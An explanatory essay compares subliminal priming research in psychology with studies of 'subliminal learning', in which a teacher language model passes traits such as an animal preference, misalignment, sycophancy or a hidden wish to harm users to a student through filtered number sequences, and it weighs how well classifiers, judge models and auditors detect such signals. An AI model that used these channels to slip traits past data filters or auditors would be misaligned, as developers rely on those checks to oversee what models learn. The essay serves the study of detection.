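# What subliminal priming research teaches about claims that AI models pick up hidden traits from training data

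## Hidden primes in people and hidden traits in training data

Subliminal priming occurs when a stimulus that a person does not consciously perceive influences what they do next. Psychologists have argued about it for more than a century. *On the other side of the mirror* (Doyen, Klein and colleagues, 2014) describes a repeating cycle in which somebody makes a provocative claim and critics then find fault with the method. Nobody doubts that reading the word "nurse" makes "doctor" easier to recognise a moment later. Psychologists disagree about words and pictures that people cannot see, and much of the disagreement arises because it is hard for an experimenter to show that somebody did not see something.

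In July 2025, *Subliminal Learning*, by Alex Cloud and colleagues, made a similar claim about artificial intelligence. It reported that one language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given) can pass a preference to another through data that never mention that preference. A model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers. After training on those lists, a second model named the owl as its favourite animal more often than before. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Cloud's group also tested misalignment, meaning a tendency towards harmful behaviour that the developer did not want, and used computer code and written-out reasoning as well as numbers. The result matters to AI companies because they often train new models on text that older ones produced, and a filter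 for unwanted content may find nothing to remove.

In both claims, a signal changes behaviour even though a check fails to find it. Many such results in psychology weakened or disappeared once researchers tested awareness properly and used larger samples. Whether the results on models could also weaken or disappear depends on how people run the experiments.

### A masked priming trial

Zerweck, Kao and colleagues (2021), in *Number processing outside awareness?*, ran a typical version with 18 students in Tübingen. Each student sat in a dim cabin about 50 cm from a screen, with two buttons to press. In each trial, a cross appeared in the middle of the screen for 420 milliseconds (ms), followed by a string of seven random letters for 67 ms, a number for 42 ms, another string of random letters for 67 ms, and a second number for 200 ms. Each number was 1, 4, 6 or 9, written as a digit or a German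 word.

The prime is the number that flashes for 42 ms, the target is the later, clearly visible number, and the masks are the letter strings. Because the masks come right before and after the prime, they limit how much of it the visual system can take in.

Participants judge as fast as they can whether the target is above or below 5, and each answer has its own button. They are given no instructions about the prime. On congruent trials, the prime and target call for the same button (a 9 before a 6, say). On incongruent trials, they call for different buttons. People responded 11.3 ms faster on average on congruent trials, so they must have processed something about the prime. Response time in this task is an indirect measure, because researchers use it to test whether the hidden signal changed some other behaviour, without asking participants about the signal itself.

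An effect of 11 ms is small compared with the ordinary variation between key presses, so detecting it takes many trials. Each participant did 256. Before the experiment, Zerweck and colleagues calculated the power of their test, the probability that it would detect an effect of a given size if the effect existed. For a true difference of 12 ms, the power was 99.74%, so about three in a thousand repeats of the experiment would miss it.

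The priming effect alone does not show whether people saw the prime. The experimenters therefore gave the same participants a separate task with another 256 trials. They told everyone about the prime, ran the same sequence of displays, and asked whether the prime was larger or smaller than 5, with no time pressure. Asking outright about the hidden signal is called a direct measure. Participants got 54.1% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

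Researchers usually convert such answers into d′ ("d prime"), which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a leaning towards one of the answers. The calculation starts from the hit rate (how often the participant calls a large prime large) and the false-alarm rate (how often the participant calls a small prime large):

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve. A participant who answers "large" to 54% of the large primes and 46% of the small ones has a d′ of about 0.2. Answering "large" nine times out of ten regardless of the prime gives a d′ of 0. The average d′ in the Tübingen experiment was 0.23.

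The usual argument for unconscious perception is that if people score near chance on a direct task but still show a clear priming effect, the prime affected them outside awareness. Zerweck and colleagues reject that inference, and the dispute continues. In *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2026) used arrows instead of numbers and showed each prime for 12.5 ms. They alternated the direct and indirect tasks within a session so that tiredness would affect both. They also drilled participants in the direct task, requiring ten correct answers in a row on easy trials before going on, because they worried that a beginner may see something but still score at chance out of confusion or because the task feels hopeless. In a first session with little training, the group scored at chance for the shortest interval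 between prime and mask. With the drill and many more trials, it scored slightly above chance at that interval.

### Not seeing a stimulus and not noticing its effect

The word "unconscious" covers two situations that are easy to confuse. In masked priming, people do not perceive the stimulus. *Studying unconscious processing*, in which 32 researchers (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues) tried to agree on standards for the field, reserves the term for this case, where the participant cannot report the content that produced the effect. It excludes what it calls implicit processing, where people perceive the stimulus clearly but do not realise that it affected them.

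Most of what psychologists call social priming falls under implicit processing. In the best-known example, a 1996 experiment by Bargh, Chen and Burrows, participants unscrambled sentences containing words related to old age and then walked more slowly. As Doyen and colleagues point out, the words were in full view, and participants had to read them to unscramble the sentences. Participants supposedly missed the connection between those words and their own walking pace. Nisbett and Wilson had already distinguished in 1977 between being unaware of a stimulus, being unaware of the response to it, and being unaware that the stimulus affected the response.

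Hesselmann and Moors (2015), in *Definitely maybe*, report a complaint that social psychologists kept the same word but changed its meaning from "without awareness of the stimuli" to "without awareness of the influence of the stimuli". The checks also differ, because a study of walking pace has no hidden display to test. Experimenters have tended to rely instead on a funnelled debriefing, in which they ask the participant a series of questions after the experiment to find out whether he or she remembered the prime or guessed its purpose.

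Doyen and colleagues sensibly suggest deciding which kind of awareness matters in a study by asking whether the finding would still be interesting if people had been aware. The walking experiment's finding would still be interesting if participants had been aware of the words, but not if they had been aware of the link, since they might then just have been doing what they thought the experimenter wanted.

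Social priming has a poor replication record, but that record does not automatically apply to masked priming. Hesselmann and Moors note that a large project failed to reproduce an effect of the American flag on political attitudes, which is a social priming result. Zerweck and colleagues, however, easily reproduced the number effect in masked priming. They consider its existence beyond doubt but dispute what it shows about awareness.

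### The standard experiment with models

Cloud and colleagues ran their main experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, through a training service that OpenAI has since withdrawn, so later groups have used open-weight models, which anyone can download and train. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) reran the original code on several of these, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma 3 4B. Most of the settings below come from their paper, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*.

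The experimenter turns an ordinary model into a teacher by adding a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before every conversation. It begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." The preference for owls is the trait. The experimenter then gives the teacher short lists of numbers and asks it to continue each sequence with up to ten more, a task that has nothing to do with animals. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) includes a sample from a small model with an owl prompt. The request contained the numbers 988, 86, 218, 192 and 483, and the teacher listed the same five numbers twice, each time in a new order, with no apparent connection to owls.

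The teacher writes 30,000 such answers. A filter removes the ones that break the format, for instance by containing a word, using the wrong separators or running too long. Because the filter for numbers mostly checks form, it would catch the word "owl" but cannot detect whether 483 is a suspicious choice. From the answers that pass, the experimenter draws 10,000 as the carrier data, so that every teacher supplies the same amount.

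The student starts as a fresh copy of the same model, without the owl prompt, and is fine-tuned on the carrier data. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A hospital, for instance, might fine-tune a general model on its discharge letters so that it writes in their style. Here, fine-tuning adjusts the student's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make it more likely to produce the teacher's sequences. Van der Weijden and colleagues go through the 10,000 examples three times in batches of 66. Each pass makes about 150 adjustments, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports the same figure for its own runs at that batch size.

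Like other groups, they do not adjust every weight. They use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains small added matrices. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write it as

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where W₀ is an original weight matrix, B and A are the two thin matrices that training fills in, r is their rank, and α sets how strongly the addition counts. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000, which holds 16 million weights, LoRA at rank 8 trains only 64,000 numbers. Rank 8 is the setting that Cloud's group used for open models and that most later work has copied. Nief and colleagues argue that the effect depends heavily on it.

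After training, the experimenter asks the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings ("Name your favorite animal using only one word" is typical) and collects 100 answers to each. The score is the share of these 5,000 answers that contain the target animal's name. Nief and colleagues mention students of a wolf-loving teacher that often name the wolverine, which this simple word matching does not count.

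A student could score high because the model already tended to choose owls before training, or because training on any numbers would change which animals it chooses. To account for this, the experimenter trains a control student in the same way on sequences from the same model without the owl prompt. The effect is the difference between the two students' scores. In the reproduction, it was large for Qwen, smaller for Gemma and close to zero for a third model.

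Several steps in the experiment involve random choices, which the program fixes with a number called a seed. Changing the seed may, for example, change the order in which the student is trained on the 10,000 sequences. Van der Weijden and colleagues train five students per trait, each with a different seed, and report the average with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. In a made-up example, if five students named the owl in 30, 34, 38, 42 and 46% of their answers, the average would be 38% and the interval would run from about 30% to 46%.

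But all five students learn from the same 10,000 sequences, so the interval includes random variation from training but not from the teacher's writing. Nief and colleagues generated six datasets for most of their experiments and found that the random seed used to generate the data matters much more than the one used for training.

The next question is whether the carrier data reveal the trait. A detection test is any check for this, by a person, a filter, a statistical classifier or a judge model (another language model that rates text). Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the sequences of a teacher with a trait from those of a neutral teacher, and it reached an AUC of 0.53. AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a test separates two classes, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect score. At 0.53, given one sequence from each teacher, the classifier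 ranks the pair correctly 53 times in 100. If the scores for each teacher's sequences follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to a d′ of about 0.1, less than half the d′ of the participants in Tübingen with masked numbers.

Other groups have changed details of the procedure but kept its basic steps. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also uses 10,000 examples, rank 8 and 50 questions. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) adapts the procedure to models that have not yet learned to hold a conversation, and replaces the requests with openings such as "Here is a number sequence:". Because these models do not reliably follow instructions, the teacher gets its preference from fine-tuning.

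### Who is unaware, and who changes

The parts of the two experiments match up fairly well.

| Part | Masked priming | Subliminal learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden signal | Whether the prime is above or below 5 | The teacher's favourite animal |
| Carrier | A number on screen for 42 ms between masks | 10,000 number sequences |
| Direct measure | Judging the prime | Detection test on the sequences |
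| Indirect measure | Speed of judging the target | How often the student names the animal |
| Comparison | Incongruent trials | Control student |
| Who misses the signal | The participant | A person, filter, judge model or classifier |
| Who changes behaviour | The same participant | The student |

The carriers are less alike than the table suggests, which prompted an early objection to the name. *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga* (2025), a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, called "subliminal" somewhat misleading, because in psychology the word refers to stimuli that people could normally interpret but that fall below the threshold of conscious perception. Anyone could read a masked 9 if it stayed on the screen for a second. The number sequences are already fully visible, and looking at them longer does not reveal any reference to owls.

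In that respect, someone inspecting training data is more like the people who unscrambled sentences about old age, who saw all the words but didn't realize how the words would affect them. That comparison is also inexact, because anyone who thinks to look can see what a word like "old" means. The name "subliminal learning" has stuck anyway, and it does no harm if it means only that a student model acquires a teacher's trait from data unrelated in meaning to that trait.

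The bigger mismatch is in the last two rows. In masked priming, the participant who cannot report the prime is the same one who presses the key faster because of it, and the claim is that a prime can affect a person's responses without that person seeing it. In the model experiment, a person or a filter inspects the sequences and finds nothing, and then a separate system, the student, learns from them. The result does not depend on the student being unaware of anything, or on it being capable of awareness.

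Researchers could come closer to the psychologists' direct task by showing the sequences to the model the student was trained from and asking which animal their writer preferred. They would still be questioning the model before training and measuring the effect after it, whereas a participant in a priming study answers both kinds of question with the same brain in much the same state.

Because of this split, a weak check undermines a different claim in each field. If the direct measure in a priming study is too insensitive, the participants may have seen the primes, and the study no longer supports the claim of unconscious influence. If an inspector misses a clue in the number sequences that a better inspector would have caught, the student has still picked up the trait, as long as the control student has not. The missed clue instead weakens the safety claim that developers could not have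 found and removed the signal before training.

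## What it means for a signal to be undetectable

When psychologists call a prime invisible, they may mean that participants reported seeing nothing, or that participants could not tell one prime from another in a test. These two measures often give different results. Papers on subliminal learning use "undetectable" and "invisible" just as loosely, applying them to carrier data that have passed checks ranging from a keyword search to a trained classifier.

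### Reports and forced choices

In a subjective measure of awareness, participants report what they experienced. A common one, the Perceptual Awareness Scale, has four answers: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear image and a clear image. A prime counts as unseen if the participant reports no experience of it. In an objective measure, participants must answer a question that has a right answer, like the one about the prime in Tübingen, even if they feel they are guessing. The prime then counts as unseen if their answers are no better than chance.

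Subjective measures suffer from the criterion problem. Two people may have the same faint impression of a prime, but the cautious one answers "no experience" while the other answers "brief glimpse". The experimenter then counts the cautious person as unaware, although both saw the same amount. In their statement, Stockart and colleagues, a group of 32 researchers, advise against counting "brief glimpse" trials as unaware. Each recommendation needed approval from at least two thirds of the group. A minority objected to this one, arguing that people can glimpse a flash without any idea of what it showed.

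The group also recommends catch trials, in which no prime appears. Some people report glimpses on these too. Comparing how often people report a glimpse with and without a prime gives a d′ for their reports that doesn't depend on how cautious each person is.

Another of the ten recommendations is to record both what participants report seeing and how accurately they guess. A participant may guess better than chance yet report seeing nothing. Either that person was too cautious in reporting, or unconscious processing guided the guesses. Stockart and colleagues know of no definitive way to tell which, so they ask researchers to specify what participants were unaware of and how they measured awareness of it. *If consensus on studying unconscious processing is the answer*, a reply, argues that a better definition of "conscious" would help with the remaining measurement problems.

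Inspectors of training data don't have to decide what counts as conscious, because they can test whether two teachers write different numbers by comparing frequencies. They still face the criterion problem when they use judge models. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, gave the model Olmo 3 one of several hidden system prompts, such as a love of owls or a secret desire to harm the user, and had it answer everyday moral dilemmas. Judge models then had to pick the prompt behind each answer from six options, one of which was "no prompt". GPT-4.1 favoured "no prompt" for 91% of the answers, and Olmo itself did so for 62%.

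A judge that cautious would miss most traits even if it were sensitive to them. Amram therefore estimated each judge's leanings on other questions and subtracted them. Given 30 answers to judge from, one judge then got 17% right, the same as guessing, and the other got 23%. Caution was therefore not the main reason for the failure in this case.

A similar bias did distort the result in an earlier version of the same paper. That version's main example was a pair of teachers, one loving owls and the other eagles, whose number sequences the judges seemed unable to tell apart. The judges had seen the two candidate prompts in only one order. When Amram scored the judges using both orders, which cancels any preference for the first or second option, they did about as well as the paper's proposed method, and Amram replaced the example.

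### Asking about the right feature

Stockart and colleagues recommend that the objective test ask about the feature that is supposed to affect behaviour. If the priming effect depends on whether a number is above or below 5, the test should ask exactly that. Asking whether anything flashed is too strict, since people may notice a flicker without taking in the number. A harder question is too lenient. For example, a participant who glimpses the eyes of a masked face may be unable to say whether the face is male or female. That participant scores at chance and is recorded as unaware, although the glimpse might be enough to produce the effect.

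For training data, comparing a teacher that has a trait with a teacher that has no system prompt is like asking whether anything flashed, because almost any system prompt may change a model's output a little. Amram found that a test for "a hidden intention" perfectly separated the owl-loving teacher's written answers from those of a model with no prompt, in batches of 30, although the owl prompt contains no hidden intention. The test had mostly responded to the presence of a prompt. Telling an owl teacher from an eagle teacher comes closer to testing for the feature of interest, because their prompts differ only in the animal.

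Even a real difference between two traits may not be the one the student learns from. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, found that a teacher's numbers tend to rise with the size and speed of the animal it is told to love. But when they made the numbers of a raven teacher and a snail teacher equally large on average, the student picked up just as much of the preference. A broad ban on certain characters left the two teachers' character frequencies 81% as different as before, but cut the transfer to a quarter. A detector that measured the size of the numbers could therefore tell ravens from snails without detecting what the student learns from.

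### From no keyword to no difference at all

Claims that carrier data hide a trait come in at least five strengths.

| Claim | Check behind it | What could still reveal the trait |
|---|---|---|
| No keyword | A word list or format rule | Anything not on the list |
| Unnoticed by readers | People read samples | Patterns too faint to notice by reading |
| Unnoticed by a judge model | Somebody asks a model | Information that does not reach the model's answer |
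| Inseparable by a trained classifier | A classifier learns from labelled examples | Patterns the classifier cannot represent, or a larger test |
| Inseparable by any statistic | Proof that both teachers write the same distribution of data | Nothing |

A keyword check removes many answers written in ordinary text but finds almost nothing to remove in number sequences. Amram discarded every written answer that mentioned animals, nature or trains, which was 48% of the owl teacher's answers and 2% of those from the model without a prompt.

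Passing such filters shows only that those filters missed the signal. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, filter their data with matching rules and a GPT-4.1 judge, and warn of traits passing through "a channel undetectable by behavioural audits or data filtering". Yet they find the trait by training copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher and looking for the change in the weights that recurs most consistently. When they amplify that change, the model starts to mention the animal in answers about other topics. Anyone able to train a few models on the data could therefore detect the trait.

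Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filters in the original study had missed some references related to the trait, according to Scientific American. Cloud's group acknowledged the possibility but maintained that the effect appears without such references.

Claims about what human readers can detect have the least evidence. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* calls the patterns "invisible to human inspection" without testing any humans. According to IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, Cloud's group reviewed examples by hand and judged them neutral in meaning. Amram read many answers from the model with the hidden goal of causing harm and found it very hard to detect any intention in them.

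These are subjective reports by a few people who already knew the trait. This literature seems to lack a formal test that scores a group of readers who do not know the answer. Such a test would be cheap to run. Volunteers could study labelled sequences from an owl teacher and an eagle teacher, then sort new ones, and the experimenter could compute d′ as in a priming study. Volunteers would probably score close to chance on number sequences, but how close is unknown.

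Researchers have tested judge models more formally, and some of the tests are demanding. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* describes one from work on a variant called phantom transfer. In that test, the judge is told the target of the preference and has to flag even subtle signs of it. Cloud told *Scientific American* that even the model that wrote the numbers could not identify the trait behind them better than chance.

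Amram found that a model can hold this information without being able to report it. The method uses a base model, which has learned to continue text but has had no training as an assistant. Amram puts a short description at the top of a transcript, either of an assistant that loves owls or of one that loves trains, and calculates how probable a given number sequence is after each. The score is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

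Λ(x) = log P(x | owl description) − log P(x | train description)

This score is computed without asking the model for its judgment. On a single sequence, it separated owl teachers from train teachers with an AUC of 0.62. Adding up the scores of 30 sequences raised the AUC to 0.96, while judge models given the same 30 sequences reached 0.61 (Olmo) and 0.68 (GPT-4.1).

The gap was wider for the secret wish to harm the user. In batches of 30 filtered answers, the base model's probabilities distinguished that teacher from an unprompted model with an AUC of 0.94. As judges, GPT-4.1 and Olmo scored 0.48 and 0.36. Olmo's own probabilities, calculated with the real prompts, did even better than the base model's. This result is closer to masked priming than the standard experiment is, because the same model fails to detect the signal when asked directly, even though the signal measurably affects its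 probabilities.

A judge can also fail as a detector even when its scores almost completely separate the two sources. When the judges had to distinguish owl sequences from sequences written without a prompt, their AUCs were 0.02 and 0.21. Chance is 0.5, so the judge with an AUC of 0.02 ranked the two sources almost perfectly, but the wrong way round. Amram did not reverse the scores, because an inspector would need labelled examples to know that they should be reversed.

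A trained classifier has such examples, and so does anyone who counts characters. Kim and Choi counted how often each character appeared at each position in their teacher models' output. One teacher, told to love slugs, wrote 8 as the second digit slightly too often. The researchers treated a difference as a finding only if it appeared in one set of 12,288 answers, recurred in a second set of the same size, and exceeded a noise floor. They set the floor by comparing pairs of neutral system prompts. Without it, outputs from two neutral prompts differed in 8 to 40 such features. These comparisons serve the same purpose as catch trials in a priming study. Even with the floor, they found a telltale character in 84 of 96 combinations of trait and format for one model and 47 of 96 for another.

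For teachers given the trait by fine-tuning, the same count showed no detectable difference in any of 144 combinations. Yet when Kim and Choi banned digits, fine-tuned teachers that were supposed to be writing numbers began to write the animal's name, so they did have the trait. Cloud's group had found that fine-tuned teachers pass traits on too. If they do so here, their output must differ in a way this count doesn't measure, or by too little for it to detect.

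### Why some detector must exist

Carrier data that transmit a trait cannot belong in the last row of the table. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* explains that the two teachers' outputs must differ somehow, or training on them would have no effect.

Suppose that two teachers answer the same requests and only one has the trait. Let P be the probability distribution of the trait teacher's datasets after filtering, and let Q be the same for the control teacher. Fine-tuning on a dataset, with some random choices, produces a student, and the student's answers to the questions about animals give it a score between 0 and 1. If P and Q were the same, the average scores of the two teachers' students would be equal, so if the averages differ, P and Q must differ.

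The size of the effect also sets a minimum for the size of the difference:

|average score under P − average score under Q| ≤ TV(P, Q)

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. In a made-up case, students of the owl teacher name the owl 40% of the time and control students 10%, so TV is at least 0.30. If a dataset is equally likely to come from either teacher, someone who receives it can in principle identify its source with probability (1 + TV)/2, which here is at least 65%. The experiment itself is one way to reach 65%, by training a student on the dataset, asking for its favourite animal, and guessing the owl teacher if it names the owl and the control teacher otherwise.

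The argument depends on a difference that holds on average across newly written datasets. Van der Weijden and colleagues used only one dataset per trait, so a quirk of that dataset could also have made their students differ from the controls. The argument is also about whole datasets, so any single sequence may contain only a tiny part of the difference.

It also leaves open how hard the detector is to find. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that no test for telling two known sources apart beats the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the data. Amram calculated this ratio using the generating model and its real system prompts, and the ratio distinguished owl from eagle perfectly with ten responses. But this calculation requires the hidden prompts, and an inspector who already had them would have little need for the test.

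Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, asked whether someone without the prompt could work back to it from the data. They take the original model, try out a system prompt s, and measure how badly the model then predicts the teacher's answers. This average loss splits into two parts:

L(s) = H(teacher) + KL(teacher ‖ model with prompt s)

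H, the entropy, is the randomness in the teacher's own answers, which no prompt can remove. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions are from the teacher's. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two match, as they do when s is the teacher's own prompt. Under mild conditions, every other prompt gives a higher divergence, so the teacher's prompt can be identified from the data. The proof assumes unlimited data, sampled from the teacher's full distribution without a filter, and real experiments don't fully meet those assumptions.

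Searching every possible prompt is infeasible, so Hu and colleagues approximate the search. They first put 128 vectors in place of the system prompt and adjust them until the model predicts the number sequences well. Then they ask the model to put the vectors into words, and they keep the wordings that fit the data best. With four animals and five runs for each, 18 of the 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. Seven other search methods found a prompt naming the right animal in none of their 20 runs, so someone who had tried only those methods might have concluded that the signal in the data was undetectable.

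The method also recovered the trait from datasets that had not passed it on to the students trained on them. Any data that change the student on average must be detectable in principle, but data can be detectable without having that effect.

### When a failed test shows little

If a trait really passes to the student, a difference must exist, so a detection test that finds none has missed it. Psychologists have long dealt with tests that miss things. In a contextual cuing experiment, people search for a target among distractors, all in full view. Some arrangements repeat, and people become faster at finding the target in those. When later asked whether they recognise the repeated arrangements, they often seem to be guessing, so many researchers concluded that the learning was unconscious.

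*Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) reports that Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks pooled 67 of these experiments, none of which had found statistically significant awareness. The pooled Cohen's d was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.22), meaning that the average participant scored 0.16 standard deviations above chance. The tests had an average power of about 0.2, so on average they would miss a real effect about four times out of five.

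Shanks takes the result to suggest that the learning was conscious, which is more than the data support. An average of 0.16 could come from a minority of participants who recognised a few arrangements, and it does not show that recognising them made anyone faster. But it does refute the claim that participants in these experiments were, as a group, at chance.

Priming studies often measure awareness less carefully than priming. Stockart and colleagues cite a reanalysis of 12 studies in which the awareness test had about 82 trials on average and the priming task about 335. For a participant close to chance, 82 trials give a d′ with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 0.28, which is larger than the average d′ of 0.23 in the Tübingen experiment. With 335 trials, the standard error would be about 0.14. Stockart and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers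 justify the number of trials in both tasks and say so when the awareness test is too imprecise to rule much out.

The AUC of 0.53 that van der Weijden and colleagues report for their classifier raises the same problem. They describe it as near chance and conclude that the two sets of sequences are "not meaningfully separable". Whether 0.53 is near chance depends on the number of sequences in the test. If there is no difference to find, the standard error of an AUC with n test sequences from each teacher is

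SE = √((2n + 1) / 12n²)

The table applies this to three test sizes. The last column gives the power to detect a true AUC of 0.53 at the usual 5% significance level.

| Test sequences per teacher | Standard error | Distance of 0.53 from chance | Approximate 95% interval | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.029 | 1.0 standard errors | 0.47 to 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 2.3 standard errors | 0.50 to 0.56 | 0.64 |
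| 10,000 | 0.004 | 7.3 standard errors | 0.52 to 0.54 | Above 0.99 |

The paper gives neither the size of the test set nor a confidence interval for the AUC of 0.53. With 200 sequences per teacher, the result would be about as informative as a typical contextual cuing test. It would be consistent with both no difference and a true AUC of 0.59, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3. With 10,000 sequences per teacher, it would be very strong evidence that the classifier had found something. A large test was possible, because each teacher had written 30,000 sequences. If the researchers had set aside a fifth of them for testing, an AUC of 0.53 would be more than five standard errors from chance.

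"Not meaningfully separable" could still fairly describe a difference that is real but too small to help a filter. It does not support the paper's further conclusion that no specific number produces the preference. The paper's classifier, a logistic regression, adds up weighted features, so it can miss a pattern that depends on a combination of numbers unless someone supplies that combination as a feature. It could also miss a single telltale number that appears in very few sequences.

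### Making a null result informative

One remedy is to plant a signal of known strength and check that the test finds it. Some priming studies mix in clearly visible primes for a similar purpose, and to keep participants from giving up. Stockart and colleagues could not agree on whether to recommend this practice, because there is evidence that visible primes make the hidden ones easier to see. Visible primes may also make people more reluctant to report a faint impression.

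Discouragement can't affect a classifier's performance, and planted examples need not change how a fixed test treats the rest of the data. Hu and colleagues reran their comparison on data in which the teacher's instruction was openly visible in its answers. Several of the methods that had failed on the animal data then recovered prompts related to the instruction. So those methods worked, and they had failed on the number sequences because the signal there was harder to extract.

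*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) applies the same check to an auditor that examines the finished student instead of the data, comparing it with students trained without a trait. In Gemma 3 1B, the auditor identified a planted trait that only made a particular token (a word or piece of a word) more likely. When a student had learned sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the auditor flagged the student as unusual but could not identify the behaviour. It is unlikely to have failed because it was broken, since it had identified the planted trait in the same model.

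Planted examples are most useful when they are about as faint as the signal in question. A classifier that detects the word "owl" every time may still miss a digit that appears half a percentage point more often than expected.

Another remedy is to report the range of effect sizes consistent with the data. Shanks describes a study that found a correlation of 0.14 between awareness and priming, with a p-value of 0.62. The 95% interval ran from −0.42 to 0.62, so the data were consistent with no relationship but also with a strong one.

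An equivalence test turns this into a rule. The researcher decides in advance which differences are too small to matter, and claims equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies within those limits. Suppose the limits are AUCs of 0.48 and 0.52. If the classifier is truly at chance, about 3,600 test sequences from each teacher give an 80% probability of passing with the customary 90% interval. An observed AUC of 0.53 would fail at any sample size. Choosing the limits is the hard part, because a difference that is negligible in one sequence may still affect a student trained on 10,000 of them.

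A Bayes factor compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses, so it can favour "no difference", which a non-significant p-value cannot do. The researcher must first specify what a difference would look like. Suppose any difference would raise the AUC above 0.5 by an amount that follows the upper half of a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05. An AUC of 0.53 from 200 sequences per teacher then gives a Bayes factor of about 1.2 in favour of a difference, which is almost no evidence either way. With 1,000 sequences per teacher, the same AUC gives a Bayes factor of about 6. Even an AUC of exactly 0.50 would favour "no difference" by only 2 to 1 with 200 sequences per teacher, 4 to 1 with 1,000, and 12 to 1 with 10,000.

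## Detecting one item and learning from thousands

An AUC of 0.53 is almost useless for deciding whether one number sequence came from an owl-loving teacher. But a student trains on 10,000 sequences, so a fair comparison would let the inspector use all 10,000 too. Priming researchers spent years making a similarly uneven comparison between people's accuracy at judging a single prime and an effect averaged over thousands of key presses.

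### The argument from a significant priming effect

Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming*, break the usual argument for unconscious perception, which they call the standard reasoning, into four steps:

1. People who try to classify the primes score close to chance.
2. The same primes have a statistically significant effect on how fast people respond to the targets.
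3. Therefore response times are more sensitive to the primes than people's answers are.
4. Answers reflect conscious processing and response times mostly reflect unconscious processing, so people process the primes better unconsciously than consciously.

Psychologists have long argued about whether answers and response times correspond neatly to conscious and unconscious processing. Meyen and colleagues set that dispute aside because they think the argument for unconscious processing fails at an earlier step. Poor classification and a significant priming effect do not show that response times are more sensitive than answers.

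Classification accuracy is the share of individual primes that a person classifies correctly. Running more trials makes the estimate of that share more precise but does not raise the share itself. The priming effect is a difference between two averages, which can also be estimated more precisely with more trials, so even a tiny real difference eventually becomes statistically significant.

Meyen and colleagues compare this to guessing a newborn's sex from its weight. Boys weigh about 100 g more on average, but the weights overlap so much that the best guesser would be right only 55% of the time, a d′ of 0.25. If someone weighs 3,000 boys and 3,000 girls, however, the two averages will differ by almost ten standard errors, even though each weight is no more informative than before.

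### Unconscious lie detection

In 2014, Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues reported in *Some Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection* that "indirect measures of deception detection are significantly more accurate than direct measures". The Association for Psychological Science's *Response Times Do Not Imply Accurate Unconscious Lie Detection* describes the experiment. Participants watched interviews with suspects who all denied stealing a $100 bill from a bookshelf, though half of them had stolen it. When participants had to say who was lying, they were right 49.6% of the time.

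Participants then sorted words such as "honest" and "deceitful" into two categories, truth and lie. A masked photo of a suspect flashed up before each word. Participants were slightly faster when the photo matched the word, such as when a liar's face came before "deceitful". Ten Brinke's group concluded that people detect liars better unconsciously than consciously, and the BBC advised its readers to trust their instinct.

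The group had published its data, so Franz and von Luxburg (2014), in *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy*, could check how well the response times identified liars. Participants were 4.4 ms faster on average when photo and word matched, while their individual response times had a standard deviation of 146.5 ms. There were 66 participants, with about 180 trials each per condition, so the standard error of the difference should be roughly

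146.5 × √2 / √(180 × 66) ≈ 1.9 ms

The actual standard error was 2.0 ms, so an effect of 4.4 ms is a little over two standard errors from zero and is statistically significant (p = 0.03).

On a single trial, however, the 4.4 ms difference has to be detected against the full 146.5 ms of variation, which gives a d′ of 0.03. If response times follow bell curves, someone who guesses "match" whenever a participant responds faster than usual will be right 50.6% of the time. Franz and von Luxburg got the same figure from the real data. Even when they picked the best cut-off for each participant after seeing the correct answers, they reached only 53.7%, slightly below the 54% accuracy in conscious lie detection that ten Brinke's group had described as "incompetence".

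According to the Association for Psychological Science, ten Brinke and colleagues declined to write a rebuttal and said they hoped experts would refine the methods for such comparisons. Franz and von Luxburg argue that these data give no reason to think unconscious processing detects liars, though they do not deny that such processing exists.

### Putting both measures on one scale

Meyen and colleagues turned this criticism into a general method. They count a response faster than the participant's median as a guess that the trial was congruent, and a slower one as a guess that it was incongruent. They can then calculate hits, false alarms and d′ as in the direct task, and test whether d′ differs between the two tasks. No other rule for guessing from response times is more accurate when there are equal numbers of both kinds of trial and the response times follow normal or lognormal distributions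 with equal spread.

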